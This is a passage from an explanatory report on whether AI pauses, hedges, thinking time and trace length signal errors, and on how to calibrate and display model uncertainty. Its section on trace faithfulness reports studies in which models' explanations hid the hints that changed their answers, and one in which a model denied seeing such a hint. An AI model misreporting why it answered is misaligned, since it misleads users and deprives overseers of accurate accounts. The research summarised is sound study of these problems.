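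Most of the first-person group's advantage didn't depend on whether a particular answer had a hedge. Its members' final answers were correct 75.7% of the time when the assistant hedged and 73.6% when it didn't, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. Perhaps an assistant that sometimes admits doubt makes people more careful with all its answers, or these 92 people may have happened to be more careful from the start.

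Hedges placed at random can't help users identify wrong answers. In the first-person group, the signal detection measure of how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones (*d′*) was 1.26 without a hedge and 1.29 with one. In the impersonal group, it fell from 1.18 to 0.91. In both groups, the hedge mainly made people less ready to accept an answer. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers still grew slightly, because people had been accepting nearly all the right answers and had more room to reject wrong ones.

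### How pauses, fillers and hedges differ

A silent pause is the most ambiguous, because it can suggest care, doubt or a fault. An "um" shows that the system is still working, so the listener only has to decide whether it expresses doubt or is just a habit of speech. A spoken or written hedge, such as "I'm not sure", states the doubt directly, and only the reason for it remains unclear.

When Kim and colleagues asked 186 people why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 102 said that it had been unable to answer the question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought that it was avoiding liability or trying to appear thoughtful. About 21% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's own limits, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

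A designer who wants to convey doubt should therefore state it in words and, ideally, give the reason. A tenant who reads "I'm not sure, because your lease may have its own clause on cleaning" knows what to check. Pausing for five seconds instead might make the answer seem more carefully considered.

### What hedges cost

An objection to hedges is that they also make people reject right answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a first-person hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by 3.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8.4. An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance by 11.7 and 15.2 points, respectively. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, with only four right and four wrong AI answers.

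Whether hedging helps users overall depends on how often the assistant is right. If the invented assistant, with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, put a first-person hedge on every answer, and the hedges had the same effects as in the experiment, users would accept about 2.4 fewer right answers and 1.7 fewer wrong ones. They would benefit overall if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With impersonal hedges, users would accept 9.4 fewer right answers and 3.0 fewer wrong ones, and that threshold would rise to about 3.1 times. Hedging every answer is the worst case, and using a good uncertainty estimate to choose which answers to hedge would leave more of the right ones unhedged.

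Hedges can also make people less willing to use an AI. On a five-point scale, people's intention to use the AI averaged 3.25 when it never hedged, 2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. Their beliefs about its trustworthiness hardly differed. First-person hedges reduced the number of right answers only slightly but made the AI less appealing, while impersonal hedges reduced right answers more without making it less appealing. An assistant that hedged less than half the time would probably put fewer people off.

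Emphasising a hedge may lower trust more than the hedge alone. Among the written forecasts in the second experiment by Stokes and colleagues, people trusted the version with no hedges most and the one with italicised hedges least.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Readers tend to overestimate an answer's accuracy when it contains no hedge. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate.

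The researchers then tested explanations worded to express different degrees of confidence. For explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both improved with all three language models, although people's confidence generally remained less accurate than the model's.

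This use of hedges is more promising than scattering them at random, but the researchers selected the matching explanations after collecting the ratings. They also measured confidence, not reliance. The effect of length further complicates design, because a hedge with three paragraphs explaining the doubt may make the answer more convincing. Sun and colleagues found that people trusted reasoning more when it sounded certain, which is another reason to check the tone of any explanation that accompanies a hedge.

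### The same doubt in different languages

An English hedge may not have the same strength in translation. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) used GPT-5 mini to write answers with varying degrees of confidence in seven languages. Ten people per language each read 80 answers and gave a lower and an upper limit for how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was right.

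| Language | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| English | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| French | 37.2% | 62.5% |
| German | 36.5% | 60.8% |
| Italian | 47.2% | 68.8% |
| Hindi | 39.0% | 68.0% |
| Chinese | 41.3% | 65.6% |
| Japanese | 34.3% | 59.9% |

The limits were 22 to 29 points apart on average, so even a single reader takes a hedge to mean a range of probabilities. Languages differed most at the extremes. Italian and Hindi speakers saw more confidence in the most doubtful answers than other readers did, and Japanese speakers saw less in the most confident ones.

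These differences may come partly from the phrases themselves, because GPT-5 mini may have written weaker expressions of certainty in Japanese. Native speakers didn't check the phrases in every language before the study. The researchers also excluded people who gave very low ratings to confident phrases or very high ratings to doubtful ones, including three of the ten Hindi speakers. This removed careless participants but may also have removed some who understood the phrases differently.

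Terranova and colleagues also found that the confidence readers saw in a hedge often differed from the model's internal confidence and from the percentage it stated when asked. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities matched their accuracy best, followed by their hedges and then their stated percentages. Calibration was generally best in English, so users of other languages may get hedges that are less accurate as well as harder to compare.

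Confident wording is a risk in every language researchers have compared. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), people relied on confidently worded answers 65% of the time on average. The researchers multiplied reliance rates like this one by how often a model was confidently wrong, to estimate the chance that someone would rely on a wrong answer because it sounded sure. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model they tested, the estimate averaged nearly 10%. The calculation assumes that people rely on confident wording equally often whether the answer is right or wrong.

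Before releasing an assistant in a new language, a company can ask native speakers to give a percentage range for each of the assistant's standard hedges. If "probably" suggests 70% to English readers and its translation suggests 50%, the translators need a different word.

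## Checking whether thinking time and hesitation predict errors

Even when users interpret pauses and hedges correctly, these cues help only if they accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. In most experiments so far they couldn't help, because the researchers added them without regard to which answers were wrong. But an assistant's answers also vary naturally in how long they take, how often "wait" and "hmm" appear in their traces, and whether they include a hedge. An assessor can test whether these natural cues predict errors before deciding whether to show them.

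### Scoring a cue with the AUROC

The test needs questions with known answers, preferably similar to the ones users ask. The assessor asks the assistant each question, records its thinking time or hesitation, and marks the answer right or wrong.

Suppose an assistant answers five questions about tenancy. Its two wrong answers took 12 and 30 seconds, and its three right answers took 5, 8 and 20 seconds. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer took longer in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In general,

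AUROC = *P*(*s*wrong > *s*right) + ½*P*(*s*wrong = *s*right),

where *s* is the value of the cue and ties count as half. For a cue that is either present or absent, such as a hedge, the formula reduces to ½(1 + *W* − *R*), where *W* is the share of wrong answers with the cue and *R* is the share of right answers with it. A hedge that appears on 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones therefore scores 0.6.

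An AUROC below 0.5 means that the cue tends to rank correct answers as more likely to be wrong than actual errors. The AUROC depends only on how the cue ranks the answers, so it doesn't give the probability that a 30-second answer is wrong, which also depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes.

If graders mark long answers down for being long, length will appear to predict errors even if it doesn't. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by checking only whether the final number or letter matched the correct one.

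### Clock time

Seconds are the easiest cue to display and probably the hardest to interpret. The time to first word of a reasoning model is roughly

queueing time + (tokens in the trace ÷ tokens written per second).

A 1,000-token trace takes 10 seconds to generate at 100 tokens a second and 40 seconds at 25. A user at a busy time could therefore wait four times as long for the same trace and answer, excluding time in the queue. Caching and answer length distort the total time further.

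A higher effort setting makes the model write more for every question. If an assessor combines records from several settings, long waits will come partly from hard questions and partly from higher settings, which may have improved the answers.

It is better to count tokens within one model and one setting. Developers can sometimes do this even when the company hides the trace. Lee and Lai (2025) couldn't read o3-mini's traces, so in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* they compared them using the reasoning token counts OpenAI reported. All 12,920 counts were multiples of 64, so the measure is too coarse to show small differences between short traces.

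### The length of the trace

Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning traces. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) proposed using length as a measure of confidence, and two studies from autumn 2026 show how well this works on newer models.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested three open-weight reasoning models on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, olympiad mathematics and graduate-level subjects. On every benchmark, the median reasoning trace was longer for wrong answers than for right ones, at 1.33 to 4.79 times the length. But the lengths overlapped widely. Trace length predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.686, which means that a randomly chosen right answer would have a longer trace than a randomly chosen wrong one nearly a third of the time.

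When Braun and colleagues compared only outputs of similar length, the AUROC for length fell to 0.524. Length can hardly distinguish between answers that are almost equally long, so this drop isn't evidence against using it. The comparison is useful for checking whether another cue adds information beyond length.

Althoubi found a much stronger relationship between output length and errors in mathematics. The study tested eight configurations of open-weight models, four with reasoning and four without, and collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the AUROC for output length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929. The highest score came from a Gemma model with no special training in reasoning, so the relationship doesn't depend on such training. Harder mathematics problems need more steps, and models fail on them more often.

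On the four other tests, solution length was less informative for all eight configurations, with AUROC falling by 0.079 to 0.220. Two of those tests were multiple-choice, and AUROC on them ranged from 0.521 to 0.798. Length probably varies less with difficulty when the model only has to choose a letter, and some right answers are lucky guesses, which no cue can distinguish from wrong guesses.

Guessing can considerably lower the highest AUROC a cue can reach when predicting errors. One model answered 38.6% of four-option science questions correctly, where chance is 25%. If it could reliably answer a share *K* of the questions and guessed the rest at random, then *K* + ¼(1 − *K*) = 0.386, which gives *K* = 0.18. About 53% of its right answers would then be guesses, and even a cue that perfectly identified the guesses would have an AUROC of only about 0.735. An assessor who ignored this limit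 might dismiss a useful cue.

On some tasks, longer traces go with better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) divided each model's traces into quarters by length. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 out of 1 in the shortest quarter and 0.58 in the longest. The relationship was weak in every model, but it was the opposite of the one in mathematics. A timer that helps flag errors in algebra could therefore be useless or even misleading on tenancy law, and an assessor can find out only by testing it on tenancy questions.

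### Long traces without likely errors

Lee and Lai showed that a model's reasoning trace can also lengthen because a task conflicts with a stereotype. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories and respond faster to familiar pairings than to unfamiliar ones. In one version, they instructed a model to always categorise men under "career" and women under "family", then gave it a name to place, such as Steve. The other version reversed the rule. They counted reasoning tokens instead of measuring response time.

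Across ten such tests, o3-mini used an average of 53.33% more reasoning tokens for pairings that went against the usual association. Three other models showed the same pattern on most of the tests. The pattern also appeared with harmless subjects, such as pairing insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026), a short account for general readers, describes the extra tokens as extra effort.

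The prompt stated the rule in both versions, so the right category was clear. Lee and Lai compared token counts, not error rates, and their results give no reason to think that longer traces led to more mistakes. If the pattern extends to ordinary questions, an assistant that shows a timer might appear to hesitate more over a male nurse than a female one, even when it is equally accurate about both.

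Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly did the reverse, writing longer traces for stereotypical pairings of race and gender. Lee and Lai attribute this to safety training, although how much the model discussed bias in its traces didn't explain the difference. Refusals also took significantly more tokens than other replies in the three models that refused often enough to compare, so a long trace may end in a deliberate refusal.

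*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause. A question can push a model towards an early guess. When its later reasoning conflicts with that guess, the model tends to write a lot of redundant reflection, but its final answer may still be right.

### Hesitation words inside traces

Users who open a trace may pay more attention to its wording than to its length, because a phrase like "Wait, that can't be right" looks like direct evidence of doubt. A trace that is twice as long has about twice as much room for words like "wait", so anyone counting them needs to check that the count isn't just another measure of length.

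Althoubi found that the number of expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807 for a small Qwen model on MATH-500. After a statistical adjustment for length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Braun and colleagues counted how many different uncertainty words appeared in each trace and got AUROCs of 0.559, 0.604 and 0.634 for their three models. Among outputs of similar length, these fell to 0.521, 0.544 and 0.586.

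The wording of a reasoning trace may still help predict errors on certain tasks. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared traces after adjusting for length, model and problem. On visual puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hesitation markers per 1,000 characters than right ones. On problems about logical relations, the clearest sign of a wrong trace was repeated phrases, which a user looking for "hmm" would miss.

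What the model does after expressing doubt may also matter. A model that writes "maybe the limit is 30 days" and then checks the statute has a better chance of being right than one that moves on. *SELFDOUBT* measures this with the ratio of hedging to explicit checking, partly because trace length is inconsistent across models.

The most favourable evidence that hesitation words predict errors comes from short explanations. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), four models labelled what teachers were doing in mathematics lessons, such as restating a student's idea or pressing for a reason, and briefly explained each label. The researchers compared the labels with those of trained educators. Across 30,300 explanations, those for wrong labels contained more words such as "might" and "could", and more such as "think" and "realize". For most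 kinds of label, they were also longer.

A program trained on the wording of the explanations correctly predicted whether a label was right or wrong 81.1% of the time. It relied on vocabulary specific to each label as well as hedging. For instance, an explanation containing "verbatim" was more likely to accompany a correct label of "restating". The researchers also divided the explanations at random between training and testing, so different models' explanations of the same remark could appear in both, which may have made the task easier.

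One of the paper's examples shows why counting hedging words is risky. A model explained a wrong label by writing that the teacher was clarifying that "the measurement might not be the whole volume". Ahtisham and colleagues treat "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but it describes the student's idea about a floating object. Lawyers and doctors also use "may" and "might" for uncertain facts, so an assistant's explanation of tenancy law could contain many hedges and still be completely accurate.

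A model's token probabilities, which users can't see in the text, may predict its errors better than its words do. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked how uncertain small models were about each successive token. On school mathematics problems, the pattern of uncertainty across tokens predicted errors with an AUROC of up to 0.807, and the first 300 tokens alone predicted them nearly as well. Results on logic problems were much less consistent.

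### Hedges in final answers

Most people read only the answer, so they learn of a model's uncertainty only if it appears there. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how often models express uncertainty unprompted. Five open-weight models answered 142 factual questions in two forms. One was complete, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" The other left out an essential detail, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?"

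The models hedged slightly more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. A three-level score for how certain the wording sounded had an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

If the invented assistant, with its 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, hedged at these rates, it would hedge about 9 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. A user who rejected every hedged answer would reject more right answers than wrong ones, and one who trusted every unhedged answer would still accept 15 mistakes.

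When questions were incomplete, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed what the user meant, and their error rate rose from 39.1% for complete questions to 52.0%. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, compared with 22.3% for complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They stated an assumption or pointed out missing information in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions. For example, a tenant who asks how long "they" have to return "it", without naming a country, may get a confident answer based on the wrong country's law.

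Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They also turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible. Hedges were hard to judge, and the two raters agreed only moderately until they reread the definitions and rescored the answers, after which they agreed completely. A product with different instructions could do better, but its designers shouldn't assume that an answer without a hedge is safe.

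### How an accurate timer can mislead

Of these cues, thinking time often predicts errors best, but it is also the one users are most likely to take as a good sign. People who waited nine seconds for a chatbot's answer considered it more thoughtful than people who waited two seconds did. If the slower answers are also more likely to be wrong, even an accurate timer will encourage users to put more trust in the less reliable answers.

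Suppose the invented assistant gives 50 quick answers, 45 of them right, and 50 slow answers, 35 of them right. Slowness then predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.66, close to the average for length in the study by Braun and colleagues. Without a timer, users accept 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens if a timer raises acceptance by ten percentage points for answers that users find reassuring and lowers it by ten for the others.

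| Display and interpretation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Timer, with slowness taken as care | 59% | 35% | 24 points |
| Timer, with slowness taken as doubt | 61% | 25% | 36 points |

The timer shows the same accurate times in the last two rows. Users who take slowness as a sign of doubt get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while users who take it as a sign of care get worse. The experiments on delay can't show how large this effect would be in practice, because the length of the wait was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

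It can be correct to take a person's slowness as a sign of care. Wang reanalysed more than 4,000 attempts by people at 400 visual puzzles, along with the traces of reasoning models on the same puzzles. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces. But among people's attempts at the same puzzle, the successful ones lasted roughly 27% longer than the failed ones, whereas among the models, the failed attempts had the longer traces.

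Wang suggests that people persist selectively, giving up early on some attempts and continuing with others that seem promising. Some people who failed had made very few changes to the puzzle, while others had worked on it at length. A model, by contrast, may keep writing even when it is making no progress.

The contrast between people and models is less clear on other tests. Results for a test of intuitive reasoning were in the same direction, but on the problems about logical relations, the direction of the result for models depended on the method of analysis, and each model made only five to eight errors. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so the comparison is between different models and doesn't show whether one model's longer attempts at a problem are worse than its shorter ones.

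### More thinking on the same question

Long traces go with errors largely because hard questions cause both, so the correlation doesn't show that a model would do better if it thought less. A second invented example shows how extra reasoning can improve every kind of answer even though longer traces still go with more errors overall.

| Question | Right after short reasoning | Right after long reasoning |
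|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% |
| Hard | 40% | 60% |

Suppose a model reasons briefly about easy questions and at length about hard ones, and 90% of its answers with short traces are right, compared with 60% of those with long traces. Someone who concluded that long reasoning was harmful and cut it short could reduce accuracy on the hard questions from 60% to 40%.

Althoubi tested the effect of reasoning by turning it on and off in two Qwen models, which attempted each problem eight times. With reasoning off, the models got most attempts wrong on an average of 36.9% of problems. With it on, that share fell to 13.6%, and it fell for both models on all five tests.

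However, the remaining mistakes became more consistent. For the larger model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from about 30% to 49%. A user who asks again and gets the same answer may therefore be too reassured by the repetition. Reasoning also helps only up to a point. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and others in which forcing models to continue past their natural stopping point lowered their accuracy.

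A user who switches to a higher thinking level can reasonably expect a better answer to a difficult question, but that doesn't mean the answer that took longest on a given day is the most reliable.

### Whether a trace reflects what produced the answer

A trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. This is separate from whether it predicts errors. The hedges in the classroom explanations could indicate a wrong label even if the model wrote the explanation after choosing the label, and a faithful trace can record a mistaken argument. But faithfulness matters to anyone who reads a trace to learn why the model answered as it did.

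In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-authors showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can misrepresent why it chose an answer. They biased models towards particular answers, for instance by giving them worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models' answers shifted towards the suggested option, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

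A tenant could have the same effect on an assistant by adding, "I'm fairly sure the landlord can keep it." If the assistant agrees and cites only the lease, the tenant may mistake their own opinion, repeated back to them, for an independent legal judgement. An assessor can check for this by asking the question with and without the remark. If the answer changes but the remark doesn't appear in the trace, the trace has left out part of what caused the answer.

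Yanda Chen and co-authors applied this kind of test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where a model denied seeing any hint even though one had influenced its answer.

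Researchers disagree about how much such tests prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An earlier test treated reasoning as an afterthought if the model gave the same answer without it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) objects that this test may partly measure ability, since a model that can already solve a problem will give the same answer with or without the reasoning. The hint experiments still show that a trace can omit something that changed the answer, and a reader cannot notice the omission from the trace alone.

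Traces would also tell readers less if models came to solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

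## Linking a display to the model's estimated uncertainty

A developer can base a display of doubt on an estimate of the model's uncertainty instead of relying on the pauses and hedges that occur naturally. To do this, the developer estimates how likely each answer is to be right, calibrates the estimate on questions like those users ask, sets a threshold for showing doubt, chooses what to display, and tests the result on people.

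### Obtaining an estimate

The simplest estimate is stated confidence. The developer asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, either along with the answer or in a second request. This works with any model, and on easy material it can rank answers by likely correctness very well. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions, and stated confidence predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Those scores depend on only nine errors by one model and eight by the other.

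A model's stated confidence can carry some information even about problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then asked it to settle 87 of them. Its stated chances predicted which ones it would settle with an AUROC of 0.714.

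However, the stated number is generated text and depends on how the developer asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request, for instance by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold.

A developer can also estimate uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. Every repetition takes time and money, and the model can make the same mistake each time. When Meyer and colleagues collected three extra answers per question, agreement had AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790. All three extra answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Three repetitions also allow only four possible scores, so many answers tie.

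Developers can also estimate uncertainty from token probabilities. As a model writes, it computes a probability for each possible next token, and a low probability on the word that carries the answer suggests uncertainty. Using these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but many companies don't reveal them, and they can be far too high. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which GPT-4.1 chose pieces from a person's descriptions. Its token probabilities averaged 97% for the pieces it chose, but only 53% of its choices were right.

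No uncertainty estimate is best for every model. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared several on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The table gives the AUROC for four of the models.

| Model | Hedges by default | Hedges when told to hedge if unsure | Stated number | Agreement among repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
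| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | Not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked fairly well with GPT-5 but was no better than guessing with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges did become informative once the researchers asked for them. These scores treat a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so refusals may account for part of the results. Developers need to compare these measures on their own model, and they can include the length of the reasoning trace without extra work.

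### Calibrating the estimate

A developer can calibrate the model's stated confidence by collecting several hundred questions with known answers and recording how often the model is right at each confidence level. If the model stated 90% confidence in 200 answers about tenancy and 140 of them were right, the product should treat a stated 90% as 70%.

For word probabilities, a common method is temperature scaling. If the model gives option *i* a score *s*ᵢ, its adjusted probability is

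*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/*T*),

where the sum runs over all the options. A higher temperature *T* spreads the probability more evenly, and the developer chooses the *T* that best fits the test questions. In the puzzle, a temperature of 16.5 lowered GPT-4.1's average confidence from 97% to 53%, which matched its accuracy. But the AUROC changed from 0.644 to 0.623, so the adjusted numbers were no better at showing which choices were wrong.

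Developers can't assume that a newer model's stated confidence needs less correction. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the average score for guessing among four options and stating 25% each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being newer than several models that beat it.

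The paper also reports that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, but the two models in question, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both had a Brier score of 0.103. That score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it can't cleanly separate the two.

Calibration varied with the type of question. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of books, but slightly underconfident about facts it could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) similarly warns that a model's self-assessment becomes less reliable on unfamiliar material. A confidence correction based on trivia questions may therefore be wrong for questions about leases.

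### Setting the threshold

A calibrated estimate lets the developer choose a threshold from the harm that each kind of mistake does. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a right one, and a warning flag lowers acceptance of both by the same amount. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, a flag reduces the expected harm if *k*(1 − *p*) > *p*, which means that

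*p* < *k* ÷ (*k* + 1).

If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the assistant should flag answers that are less than 50% likely to be right. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as harmful, the threshold rises to 80%. For a drug dose, it might be 99 times as harmful, which raises the threshold to 99%. Users would learn very little from a flag on nearly every answer, so the product should send them to a reliable source instead.

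This rule ignores how users respond to answers without a flag. Suppose the invented assistant flags 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones. Its users accept 80% of answers when there are no flags at all. With flags, they still accept 80% of unflagged answers but only 40% of flagged ones. They then accept

8 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.4 = 11.2 wrong answers, and

72 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.4 = 60.8 right ones.

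| Flag and users' response | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 64 | 16 | 0 points |
| Flag on 12 wrong and 8 right answers | 60.8 | 11.2 | 20 points |
| Same flag, but users accept 90% of unflagged answers | 68 | 12 | 25 points |
| Flag on 20 answers at random | 57.6 | 14.4 | 0 points |
| Weak flag, on 12 wrong and 36 right answers | 49.6 | 11.2 | 6 points |

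The flag leads users to accept 4.8 fewer wrong answers but also 3.2 fewer right ones. If users take the absence of a flag as assurance and accept 90% of unflagged answers, they accept 0.8 more wrong answers and 7.2 more right ones than they would without that assurance. They still accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones than with no flag at all. The added assurance does more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

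Taking the absence of a flag as assurance is more dangerous when the flag misses most errors. At the rates Sadi and colleagues found for unprompted hedges, the assistant would hedge about 5 of its wrong answers and 9 of its right ones. If users accepted 40% of the hedged answers and more than about 93% of the others, they would accept more errors than if the assistant never hedged.

The weak flag in the last row catches as many errors as the good one but also marks 36 right answers. Poelitz and colleagues found something close to this when they simulated a rule that made each of three GPT models hedge whenever its uncertainty was above its own median. The rule caught 57% to 68% of wrong choices and also marked 41% to 48% of right ones.

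### Putting the estimate into words

A developer can convert the estimate into a hedge by rule, for example by adding "probably" to answers between 60% and 80%. Another option is to let the model choose its own hedges, which it does badly by default. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on ten datasets. For each claim in an answer, a judging model rated how decisive the wording sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers then estimated the first model's confidence in the claim from how consistently 20 further answers supported it. For an answer with *N* claims, the faithfulness score is

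*F* = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

Without instructions about uncertainty, the models' average faithfulness scores were close to 0.5 or below, no better than random wording. The models often sounded certain even when their repeated answers disagreed. Asking them to express uncertainty helped somewhat. The MetaFaith method added instructions that describe the model as good at sensing its own confidence and give examples of hedges. This improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the results to those of a simple instruction 83% of the time.

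Training can match a model's wording to its uncertainty better than instructions do. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to give a numerical confidence for each sentence, rewarding them when it matched how consistent their repeated answers were. The training gave extra weight to answers where the model also correctly judged how closely the two matched. Another model then turned the numbers into hedges. On a revised version of the faithfulness score, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.82 with training, compared with 0.67 using MetaFaith's instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 and 0.70 with those instructions. The instructions also lowered Llama's accuracy from 31% to 28%, although the original MetaFaith paper had found that they largely preserved accuracy.

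Faithful wording isn't necessarily accurate. If a model gives the same wrong answer all 20 times, this method counts the model as fully confident, so faithful wording states the error without hedging. Methods for matching confidence to accuracy can even make wording less faithful. On one dataset, two of them lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. Both teams had people judge the wording, but neither measured whether people accepted fewer wrong answers.

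The same hedge can also express different degrees of confidence in different tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured the average confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 datasets. When they used those averages to predict GPT-5's confidence in new answers, the predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points on the same dataset and 26 points on a different one. A user who learns from trivia questions what an assistant means by "probably" could seriously misread the word in advice about a lease.

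### Perfect hedges and real ones

Poelitz and colleagues tested how much it matters where hedges appear, in an experiment with 210 people. They used recorded puzzles in which a person who could see the target pattern, but not the AI's board, told GPT-4.1 which of 24 pieces to place. Participants, split into five groups of 41 to 43, took that person's position. They read a conversation up to one of the AI's replies and said whether they would accept the placement or step in, for instance by asking the AI to explain.

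| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Acceptance gap, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 point |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 points |
| Description plus hedges on wrong placements only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 points |
| Description plus hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 points |
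| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 points |

The researchers knew which placements were wrong and put the perfect hedges on about half of them. On those placements, acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge. The difference remained significant after a correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.014).

The real hedges appeared whenever the model's stated beliefs were spread widely enough over the 24 pieces. They marked 42 placements, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. Acceptance of the marked wrong placements fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.22). Acceptance of the 13 marked right placements fell from 87% to 49%, but the researchers didn't test that difference separately. Acceptance of unmarked wrong placements rose from 56% to 62%, as we would expect if people took the lack of a hedge as assurance, but the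 rise wasn't statistically significant either.

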